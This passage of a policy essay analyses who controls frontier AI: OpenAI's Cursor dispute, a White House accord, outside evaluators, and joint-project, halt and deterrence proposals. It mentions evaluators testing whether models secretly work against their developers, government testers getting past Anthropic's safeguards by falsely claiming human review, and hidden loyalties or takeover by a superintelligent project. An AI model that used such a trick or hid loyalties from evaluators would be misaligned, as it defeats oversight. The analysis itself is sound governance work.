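Limits on everyone could also ease the pressure on a developer to race. Suppose a month of extra testing would save a developer $2 billion in accidents and lawsuits, but the delay would lose it $1 billion in sales if its rival also waited and $4 billion if the rival went ahead. The developer would support a joint delay but refuse to wait alone. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of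 progress, and global cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed about pacing. Both companies committed to having the evaluators, probably the step that would slow them down least.

However, consulting partner governments risks leaks and delays, and equal-access rules would help companies that compete with the developer's own products. A frontier developer is therefore likely to welcome limits on what governments can order it to do but resist limits on its choice of customers.

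### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor is a coding tool that lets programmers choose among several companies' models. Elon Musk's SpaceX agreed in June to buy Cursor's maker for $60 billion in shares and completed the purchase in August, according to Shah and Kalia of Reuters. SpaceX also owns xAI, a frontier developer that competes with OpenAI.

On 28 August OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and would not provide future models, including Astra. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) says the company couldn't be confident that SpaceX would obey its terms of service. Twitter, now part of SpaceX, had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI added that Astra's abilities gave the company a new level of responsibility for how customers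 used the model. The contract allowed OpenAI to cancel for a limited time after Cursor changed owners, and OpenAI said it was giving the longest notice the contract provided, which came to 76 days.

These are serious reasons, because a supplier can't enforce its rules if it can't refuse customers who break them. But OpenAI also sells Codex, a rival coding tool, and IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that the withdrawal strengthened Codex and turned access to models into "a competitive instrument". OpenAI could have had both motives, and it didn't have to convince anyone independent that enforcing its rules was reason enough. European law would not have helped much either. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) points out that the EU's rules on switching cloud services only protect customers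 who choose to leave a provider, not those the provider cuts off.

OpenAI did not cut off Cursor's access. On 12 November it extended the access without setting a new cut-off date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX that kept its models in Cursor, by then renamed Grok Build, and opened Astra to more developers and businesses. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reported that the deal included stronger protections on the use of the models and their outputs. Neither company disclosed the price, and the protections remain vague. Clubic relays TechCrunch's guesses that OpenAI wanted the revenue before listing its shares and that SpaceX hoped to sell OpenAI data-centre capacity, but nobody has confirmed either.

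Cursor was in a much better position than most companies that build on someone else's model. Cursor said OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of its users' traffic, and its new owner had its own models and data centres. Programmers could also have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor through their own accounts.

Orsa is an imaginary 12-person company in Tolvia that sells software for checking prescriptions, all of it built on one American model. If its supplier gave 76 days' notice, Orsa might not have time to retest its software on another model, and it would have nothing to offer in exchange for an extension. A clause like the one in Cursor's contract would lower Orsa's sale price even before anyone used it, because the company could lose its only model on being sold. The supplier would therefore have some influence over who could buy Orsa.

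### The trusted partners

A smaller developer can also lose out because a government chooses other companies. In June the US commerce secretary let a group of American "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, and it has since been unclear who decides which companies count as trusted.

Anthropic and OpenAI used to choose the early users of their most powerful cyber models themselves, through programmes called Project Glasswing and Daybreak. In July two people told CNBC that the White House was now choosing them. One source said Gold Eagle, a new government clearinghouse for software flaws, would put the White House in charge of approving companies. A White House official denied this and said the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies" (CNBC, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White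 House's AI Whitelist* described membership as among the most sought-after in corporate America.

By 1 August, the administration had finished a voluntary framework for reviewing powerful models before release, but it showed the framework only to selected companies. This preview largely left out smaller and open-source developers, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). More than 25 organisations from the political left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, arguing that secrecy entrenches the largest developers.

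The government may need to keep some tests secret, since a company could train its model to pass them, but that doesn't explain why it hides who can become a partner, how to apply or how long a decision takes. Without this information, Orsa can't tell whether officials have rejected it, whether its supplier never put its name forward, or whether it could do anything to qualify. A published form, a deadline and a written reason for refusal would help without revealing any software flaws.

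### What six companies signed

On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duties (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and use, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an external auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the company's board receives both sets of findings and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

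CNA reported that the signatories met officials on 3 December and set dates. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce how it will stop its models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for its internal controls, and it will "aim" for its board committee to have reviewed its compliance.

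These controls could make an accident less likely, which would benefit Tolvia's hospitals too. But the controls don't entitle anyone to access, notice or a hearing. The six companies also meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices, and customers, insurers or governments could later expect smaller developers to follow standards they had no part in writing.

### What evaluators inside a developer can check

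In November, OpenAI announced its first agreements with outside evaluators, partly to meet its commitments under the Accord. ITPro describes what each of the four evaluators will do.

| Evaluator | What it examines | What it is trying to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Selected models, some unreleased, with training data and records of flagged behaviour | Whether a model could secretly work against its developers, and whether safeguards would notice |
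| METR | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward | How well OpenAI handles alignment and monitoring, in two separate assessments |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own alignment tests of models after training | What the tests miss |
| Goodfire | Models during training | What is going wrong inside them, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

An evaluator with this access can find problems that a customer would never see, because it can compare a company's safety claims with its monitoring records, question the engineers, and look at earlier versions of a model. Outside testing has already found flaws. Rozen and Godoy, in *Factbox-What we know about US stress tests of Google, xAI and Microsoft*, report that American government scientists got round Anthropic's safeguards with tricks such as claiming that a human had already reviewed a request. Anthropic then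 fixed the weaknesses.

Evaluators can examine only what they know about. OpenAI gives each one access "based on what each evaluation needs", so an evaluator assigned to one training run may not learn of another. Passing a test also doesn't prove that a model is safe, since the model may behave differently in use. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University told CNN that the government's testing centre lacks the staff and computing power of the big companies (Gold, 2026, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*). Private evaluators probably have the same disadvantage.

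Independence is harder to judge because the Accord names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its evaluator and largely define the job. An evaluator that hopes for another contract may soften its findings. A joint body could reduce this pressure by choosing evaluators from an approved list, paying them from a common fund and letting them publish their findings without the developer's approval, except for details that would help an attacker.

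None of the four agreements covers fair treatment of customers. An evaluator with a wider assignment could compare the model that Tolvia receives with the one American hospitals use, or check whether a developer's own product team gets new versions before Orsa does. The evaluator still couldn't stop the developer from cutting off Tolvia or Orsa, and it might not know about a private request from the government.

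### When safety coordination becomes a cartel

If three leading developers agree to wait three months before starting any very large training run, their safety teams get more time. The companies also spend less and can sell their existing models for longer before a better one drives down the price. A smaller competitor might use the three months to catch up, unless the leaders also persuade the government to require a licence that only they can get.

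American courts are wary of competitors who restrict competition in the name of safety. In the 1970s a society of engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). A private agreement among AI companies to delay new models could face the same objection, and a government official's presence at the talks wouldn't by itself make it lawful. Congress could permit particular kinds of coordination, which would at least force the companies to explain in public what they wanted to agree on.

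A safety agreement differs from a cartel mainly in what the parties agree about. Developers can share a warning about a dangerous ability, or agree to stop when a published test shows that a model is dangerous, without discussing prices, customers or who may buy chips. It also matters which companies the agreement restrains. A pause that applies only above a very high level of computing power restrains the leaders, while an expensive licence for every model falls mostly on companies trying to catch up. An agreement is easier to trust if any company that meets its terms can join, if someone outside the industry decides when the danger has passed, and if it ends unless that person renews it.

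On the public record, the Accord isn't a cartel, because it concerns monitoring and audits and sets no limits on output or prices. The regular meetings on standards carry more risk. An American case from the 1980s shows how incumbents can misuse a standards body. Makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, wanted to keep plastic conduit out of an influential electrical code. Steel interests recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote at its annual meeting, where the proposal to approve plastic lost 394 to 390. The Supreme Court held in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) that the campaign wasn't immune from antitrust law. The Accord's six companies wouldn't need to recruit voters to exclude a rival's approach, because they choose who attends their meetings.

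### Fair terms, compute, seats and contracts

Competition law has sometimes forced the owner of an essential facility to share it. A group of railways controlled the bridges and terminals that trains needed to cross the Mississippi at St Louis. In *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association* (1912), the Supreme Court required the group to admit other railways on just and reasonable terms, and to give those that didn't join nearly equal service terms. A frontier developer could have a similar duty to sell to Orsa on the terms it gives its own product team.

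Current law probably wouldn't impose that duty. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) the US Supreme Court warned that forced sharing could discourage investment and turn courts into "central planners". The EU's top court is somewhat more willing to require sharing, but in *Bronner* (1998) it refused to make a newspaper publisher open its home-delivery service to a small rival, because the rival had other ways to reach readers. By that standard, Cursor would almost certainly have lost a case against OpenAI. Orsa might lose too if it could move to another model, even slowly. A joint body would have to write the duty into its own rules.

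The price rule should test whether the developer's own product would make money if it had to pay what Orsa pays for the model. Suppose the developer charges $8 for the model use behind 1,000 prescription checks and sells the same number of checks through its own product for $10. Orsa has $3 of other costs, so it loses $1 if it matches that price. The developer can claim that its product team also pays $8, but that payment never leaves the company. If its product also has $3 of other costs, it fails the test, and the developer would have to charge Orsa less than $7 or raise its own price above $11.

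Fair terms should also give all customers equal notice and access to new versions on the same day, and let an arbitrator decide whether a customer has broken the rules. In the Cursor dispute, an arbitrator could have examined Musk's record and perhaps allowed OpenAI to refuse him. The developer would need to be able to suspend a dangerous customer at once and defend the decision afterwards. These rules would still make building a frontier model less profitable, so they make more sense for established models than for new ones.

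Shared public compute would reduce Orsa's need for a supplier. If 50 small companies shared a public cluster of 100,000 chips equally, each would have 2,000, which is plenty to adapt an open-weight model and serve customers but far too few to train a frontier model. Singh and Reuel's list of state favours includes priority access to public compute, so a government could give most of the cluster to a national champion. Reserving part of it for companies below a certain size would prevent that.

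Smaller developers also need seats on the bodies that write standards and supervise audits. Such a body could give four seats each to frontier developers, smaller developers and independent testers, and require eight votes to adopt a standard, so that no group could pass one alone. A smaller developer might still not dare to vote against its only supplier, though a secret ballot would help. The body should also consider what compliance costs small companies. A $10 million audit takes 0.02% of revenue at a company that earns $50 billion, but 20% at one that earns $50 million.

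A joint project could also hold separate competitions for training, security, testing and hospital software, rather than give everything to one contractor, as Intelsat did with Comsat's management role. Few companies could bid for the training, and the first winner would learn things its rivals didn't know, so those rivals might have little chance of winning later rounds. Orsa could realistically bid for the hospital software, provided the training contractor couldn't also award that work. Bostrom expects established developers to find contract work less attractive than running their own AGI programmes, so a project might have to offer them a lot to take part.

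### Bostrom's Open Global Investment

Bostrom's alternative would give outsiders a say by selling them shares. He proposes that one or more ordinary companies develop AGI under government regulation, with investors worldwide, stronger board oversight, and protection against government seizure. He considers this close to current practice and says he offers it for comparison, without strong conviction.

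In MacAskill's plan for a joint project, companies and individuals hold shares without votes. Bostrom would let individuals, companies and governments all buy voting shares, in classes with different powers. In his example, class A shares carry one vote each, class B shares 10 and class C shares 1,000. The table applies those figures to a company with a billion shares, using a made-up number of shares in each class.

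| Class | Who might hold it | Shares | Part of the company | Part of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Anyone in the world | 900 million | 90% | 31.1% |
| B | Citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI | 99 million | 9.9% | 34.3% |
| C | Key parties from those countries, such as founders | 1 million | 0.1% | 34.6% |

Another million class C shares would give that class 51% of the votes, though it would make up only about 0.2% of the company. Bostrom also suggests a limit on foreign holdings, such as 20% for any one country. In the table, a country that held 20% of the company in class A shares would have 6.9% of the votes, while one that held every class B and class C share would own 10% of the company, within the limit, and have 69% of the votes. A useful limit would therefore have to apply to votes as well as shares.

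He argues that wide shareholding would still be fairer than an American government project, which would exclude 95.8% of the world's people. He estimates inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and approaches 1 when one person has everything. His estimate is roughly 0.90 to 0.92 for world share ownership and 0.96 for a project owned equally by all Americans. The gap is small, and it could vanish if a few founders held most of the votes.

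Bostrom's legal argument is stronger. Congress can override a treaty with a later law, but the US Constitution requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property, including property that belongs to foreigners. Rich and powerful Americans who held shares would have a personal reason to oppose a seizure. Bostrom would also spread data centres across several countries and give each partner country a key for sending regular signed messages. The American data centres would stop if they received too few of these messages. With nine partners and a minimum of four messages, any six could halt the machines by staying silent, but five could not. MacAskill's switches, by contrast, would let any single founder stop the service.

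Shareholders have much less protection against a government that wants the AI itself. A court might award them only money, years later. In Bostrom's own example, the United States seized the Black Hills from the Sioux in the 1870s in breach of a treaty, and the Supreme Court didn't uphold compensation until 1980. The Sioux have refused the money because they want the land. A government can also cut off foreign users without taking any shares, as the June 2026 order did, leaving Anthropic's ownership unchanged.

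A company's managers could also use a very capable system for themselves before shareholders could meet. One critic who replied to Bostrom on the forum LessWrong worried that the builders of a superintelligence could make it favour them over everyone else, including the other shareholders. Bostrom answered that officials and heads of charities abuse their positions too. He added that the company and the host government could each block a dangerous deployment, whereas a government project would have only one such check. The second check is an advantage while the company and the government disagree. If they act together, or if one gains control of the other, foreign shareholders have only the keys and any data centres on their own territory.

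The plan could also hurt smaller developers. Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one AGI company or several. With a single company, governments could restrict competitors' access to chips, let the company buy those competitors and waive antitrust enforcement. Orsa could buy class A shares in the company, but would have no other frontier developer to turn to if the company raised its prices.

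## Whether a joint body would itself dominate

A body that could stop the United States from training a dangerous model would need authority over the largest AI companies, their data centres and their chip suppliers. Hardly anyone could resist a body with that much power, so Tolvia might end up subject to the discretion of nine governments instead of one.

William MacAskill's plan for a joint AGI project shows how a joint body could itself dominate, because he wants the project to have at least a short-term monopoly. With no rival close behind, it could pause at dangerous points and guard its model weights more easily. Under the draft treaty in his note for Forethought, a member needs the project's approval to train any model with more than 10²⁷ calculations, and must let the project verify that the model isn't learning to automate much AI research. The same limit applies to non-members that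 want to stay in "good standing", and members cut all remaining states out of AI-related trade.

Tolvia could easily keep its good standing, since it can't train a frontier model anyway. But it would lose most of its alternatives. There would be no second frontier developer to switch to, and the project would decide whether anyone could download its models' weights. The draft also lists buying advanced chips, such as Nvidia's H100, as a benefit of membership, so Tolvia might not be able to buy hardware for a fallback. And if AI came to design most new medicines and software, a ban on AI-related trade would cover much of what a hospital buys.

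A joint body meant to guard against American power would remove the alternatives that give customers leverage over any supplier. MacAskill lists concentration of power among his main doubts about the plan.

### From a project to a world government

MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) argue in *Thoughts on AGI and world government* that the first project to build AGI might come to rule the world without anyone planning it. The builders have to decide what the system should value and whom it should obey, and the obvious choice is to give the project's board final authority. If AGI then speeds up AI research enough, the project soon has superintelligence while everyone else is far behind. It could run most of the economy, build an army, disarm other states and stop anyone else from catching up. Other governments would regain power only if the project chose to return it.

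How likely this is depends on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid improvement lasts, and whether the project can keep it going without outside suppliers. MacAskill and Hadshar don't claim to know, but they think it likely enough to plan for.

Part of their argument also weighs against a joint body. A private company is the least likely to become a world government, because its own government can watch it and take it over. Other states could threaten a single government's project with war or a chip embargo. A coalition of governments would be the hardest to check from outside, since it would have more military power, might control the whole chip supply chain, and would leave fewer rivals to oppose it.

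They still prefer a coalition of democracies to a single government, because its members can check one another. For illustration, they suppose that a democratic leader has a 20% chance of wanting to turn the project into an autocracy. If four leaders would all have to agree to this, and their inclinations are independent, the risk falls to 0.2⁴, or 0.16%.

The risk in this calculation depends on how many governments have to agree, which may be far fewer than the number that belong. Under MacAskill's main text, a major decision needs six founders to agree, so the risk would be 0.2⁶, or about 0.006%. The United States can make an ordinary decision alone, which leaves the risk at 20%. The risk is also 20% for an American seizure of the project if the shared keys and kill switches fail. Leaders' inclinations may also be correlated. If there is a 5% chance of a war scare that would push all of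 them towards autocracy, adding members can't bring the risk below 5%.

MacAskill and Hadshar defend leaving most countries out partly by counting the people represented. Going from one ruler to a coalition that represents a hundred million people multiplies that number by a hundred million, while going from there to the whole world multiplies it by less than a hundred. The argument has some force on the question that concerns them here, the diversity of moral views among those in charge. But it doesn't help Tolvia's patients, who could no more check a coalition of nine democracies than a single democracy.

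### Who would enforce loyalty and expiry

The draft treaty would let members, by a two-thirds vote, set limits on the values built into the AI. MacAskill's example is that the AI shouldn't be loyal to any single country or person. Such a limit would make it harder for an American president, or the head of the company doing the training, to turn the system against the other founders.

But an AI that obeyed the nine founders together would satisfy the rule. The draft also promises that the project won't use AI to violate any country's sovereignty, which is more useful to outsiders. The founders could train the AI to refuse orders that would break this promise. At least until someone retrained the AI, that would protect Tolvia better than a line in a treaty.

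It would be hard to tell whether the contractor had followed either rule. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that developers can't give a model a particular goal by adjusting its weights by hand, or say with certainty why it made a given choice. Evaluators looking for hidden loyalties would probably catch a crude one, but a capable contractor might manage to hide one from them.

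The project is also meant to be temporary. Members would make "definitive arrangements" within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. If they disagreed about whether AGI had arrived, an expert committee would decide.

However, nothing in the draft ends the project if members miss the deadline, so the old terms would presumably continue. The United States could wait, since it could block any amendment it disliked. MacAskill and Hadshar hope that AGI will help people design better institutions in the meantime, but the board whose powers were under review would control that AI.

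Automatic expiry might be no better. If the treaty ended, the ban on outside training would end with it, and the United States would have half the project's computing power, and probably most of its engineers, on its territory. A safer rule would stop new training at the deadline but let existing services continue until members agreed on new terms. The United States would then have a reason to negotiate, and Tolvia's hospitals would keep their model.

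Someone would still have to enforce the stop. The founders could do it with the kill switches while those worked, and courts and voters in nine democracies might help. But if the project had built superintelligence by then, it might be too powerful for anyone to enforce the treaty against it. The internal checks are therefore most effective before AGI, although they are needed more afterward.

### Other ways to divide the power

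Other arrangements would avoid a joint monopoly on building AGI, but each would leave somebody with power that Tolvia couldn't check.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Who has little or no say | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint project | The United States on most questions, with other founders on major ones | Non-members, who include most of the world's people | One founder seizes it, or the founders use it against outsiders |
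| US-Chinese halt | The two governments | Every state they don't admit to their council | Someone builds superintelligence in secret, or one of the two decides to build first |
| Rival projects under threat of sabotage | States that can damage a rival's project | States that can't | A state misreads or misses a project, and the sabotage leads to war |
| Embargo by secondary states | The coalition's members | States outside it | A superpower accepts isolation because it thinks it is close to winning |
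| Regulated private competition | Companies and their home governments | Foreign governments and customers | The companies race, form a cartel or fall under their government's control |

### A halt run by Washington and Beijing

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that thinks superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would probably kill everyone. They want governments to stop its development, perhaps for decades. A council of the United States and China would run the halt. It could admit other powerful states later, but Scher and colleagues want to limit how many parties must agree to rule changes, so that the council can act quickly.

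The agreement would ban any training run above 10²⁴ calculations, a thousandth of MacAskill's limit. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, so nobody could lawfully train an equally capable model the same way. People could keep using existing models.

Tolvia's hospitals would therefore keep working, but under supervision. The agreement would require anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) to keep the hardware in a monitored facility. Those 16 chips have 1.28 terabytes of memory. Kimi K3, the large Chinese open-weight model, needs 1.4 terabytes for its weights alone, so Tolvia could run its fallback only with the council's inspectors present.

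Scher and colleagues would also ban research that makes training more efficient. They cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that pace, in a little over six years a training run of 10²⁴ operations could match one that takes 10²⁷ today. MacAskill's project would have to cut its limit tenfold about every two years to keep covering the same abilities. His draft lets the project change the limit and doesn't list this as a major decision, so the United States could apparently lower it alone and bring smaller and smaller developers under the monopoly.

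Scher and colleagues answer the objection that a halt would encourage authoritarian government by arguing that the present course is worse, because it could leave superintelligence under the control of between one and ten people. They are right that a halt has an advantage here, since a council that stops anyone from building superintelligence can't use it to rule, whereas a joint project that builds it might. The council would still have plenty of power over Tolvia, because it could impose sanctions and its members could sabotage a project as a last resort. It would also presumably decide when superintelligence had become safe to build, and the two governments would be best placed to build it.

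The halt would last only while both governments feared superintelligence more than they feared each other. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement to wartime alliances between rivals, such as the Western Allies and the Soviet Union, and accepts that these alliances last only as long as the threat. Scher and colleagues admit that a leader who suspected a secret project elsewhere might prefer to abandon the agreement and build superintelligence first.

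### What Trump and Xi have agreed

After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it wasn't clear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. Before the summit, President Trump had written that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Afterwards he ruled out "putting on brakes" and said he was "not looking to open it up" to China while the United States was well ahead, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

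On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he didn't say whether the incident channel was working yet. On 16 November the US government tightened the rules on Chinese companies renting advanced chips abroad, and Beijing objected.

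Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found the promise in no written statement from the meeting, and Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) found that neither government had explained how it would work.

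The day after the meeting, Trump announced "joint guardrails, the two of us" but gave no details, as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported. He had rejected worldwide regulation two months earlier, so he seems more willing to accept a deal with one strong rival than a rule that binds everyone. According to *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, he also called the two countries the only leading players and said that "whoever wins SI wins".

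Joint rule by the two is still a long way off. They have agreed to talk and to warn each other, but neither has accepted a limit on its own training. They gave neither Tolvia nor any American ally a part in this agreement, and a council that grew out of these talks would probably exclude them at first too. Trump also said he wouldn't allow American companies to build data centres abroad. If he means it, allies would lose their best leverage for securing guaranteed access, and MacAskill's project could hardly put half of its computing power outside the United States.

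### Rival projects and the threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that fear of sabotage already limits what any one state can do. The United States and China could each hack the other's training runs or, at the extreme, bomb its data centres. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To keep the standoff stable, it recommends that states tell each other what would provoke an attack, build data centres away from cities and open them to outside scrutiny.

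Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage bids for supremacy, and this would apply to a joint project too. MacAskill wants his project to do training runs 3 or 10 times larger than would otherwise happen, so that it gets decisively ahead. Beijing might well see that as a bid for supremacy.

The threat of attack restrains the strongest states but does little for the rest. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish a "strategic monopoly", which would cancel out rivals' nuclear weapons, from lesser superweapons that would leave nuclear deterrence intact, such as a cyberweapon able to destroy a country's critical infrastructure. A leading state might avoid an attack by stopping short of the monopoly, yet still be able to shut down Tolvia's power grid whenever it liked. If Tolvia's hospitals used a model that ran in the same data centre as the training run, a successful Chinese attack would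 also cut off their access to the model.

Deterrence also depends on every serious contender fearing the threat. MIRI doubts that all of them would, because some leaders and companies may want to win so badly that no threat will stop them. Some people propose that a coalition of secondary states threaten an embargo. This has the same weakness, although it would at least give those states a part in making the threat.

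Even the winner might not be able to control the AI it built. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, a co-author of the strategy and now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was "hard to imagine" people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than them.

### Competition between regulated companies

Several licensed companies competing under antitrust law would be closest to the present arrangement. If one supplier tripled its price, Tolvia could turn to others, though a single order from Washington could still cut off all the American ones. Each company would also be subject to a government that could stop it.

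Competition may also not last. MacAskill and Hadshar expect that if a company were about to build AGI, its government would hastily take over and exclude foreign partners. If the government didn't, the chief executive might outwit the board or start ignoring it. They add that nobody designed or tested corporate rules to govern political power. This is probably their best argument for setting up a joint project early, because the realistic alternative to a slow negotiation among nine governments may be a sudden takeover by the US government.

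### One project or five

Fewer projects make safety easier. Having only one removes the pressure to race and leaves fewer sets of weights to guard. Suppose thieves have a 10% chance each year of stealing a frontier model from any given project, independently of the others. The chance of at least one theft in a year is then about 41% with five projects (1 − 0.9⁵), compared with 10% with one.

That advantage depends on the single project being as hard to steal from as each of the five. MacAskill concedes that involving more governments could make secrets harder to keep than in a purely American project. A monopoly would also be the world's most valuable target. If these factors raised the single project's annual chance of theft above 41%, five separate projects would be safer.

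Having more AI projects limits what any one of them can do. In reply to MacAskill and Hadshar's argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader called Ebenezer Dukakis wrote that world institutions should avoid any single point of failure and be able to survive several failures at once. This is sound advice if the projects remain roughly equal, which depends on the pace of progress.

Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly improvement in training methods. At that rate, a project that trains with ten times as much computation as its rivals is about two years ahead of them, if nothing else changes. Rivals could close that gap by improving their methods, so a single project's power would fade unless it forcibly kept others out. MacAskill also considers a much faster case, where methods improve by a factor of 100,000 in one year. Rivals could then close a tenfold gap in about ten weeks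 if they learned the new methods. Otherwise they would never catch up, because the leader would be using its own AI to find the next improvement.

If AI progress is fast and secrets are well kept, having several competing projects would be a poor safeguard, because whichever started ahead would soon dominate the others. A joint project with working internal checks, or a halt, would be better, though both carry risks. If progress is slow, a monopoly would create a danger that competition could have avoided. Fast progress with easy theft is the worst case for both monopoly and competition. A monopoly wouldn't last, and several governments and perhaps some criminals would have very dangerous systems. This strengthens the argument for halting before anyone has trained them.

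Open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by only about four months in 2026, so leads don't seem to last long. That favours having several developers for now, with outside inspection and firm guarantees of access. But it is weak evidence of what will happen once AI does most of the research, when governments may have only weeks to react.

They could agree beforehand that a joint body would start with the power to inspect large training runs but no monopoly. Its ban on outside training would begin only when independent testers found that AI had sped up AI research by an agreed amount. The ban would end after a year unless two thirds of the members, not counting the largest, voted to renew it. Tolvia would then have other suppliers for as long as competition was safe. The testers might notice the speedup too late, though. The United States would also have the least reason to accept the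 ban on the day it took effect, so its partners would need the switches and inspectors in place before then.
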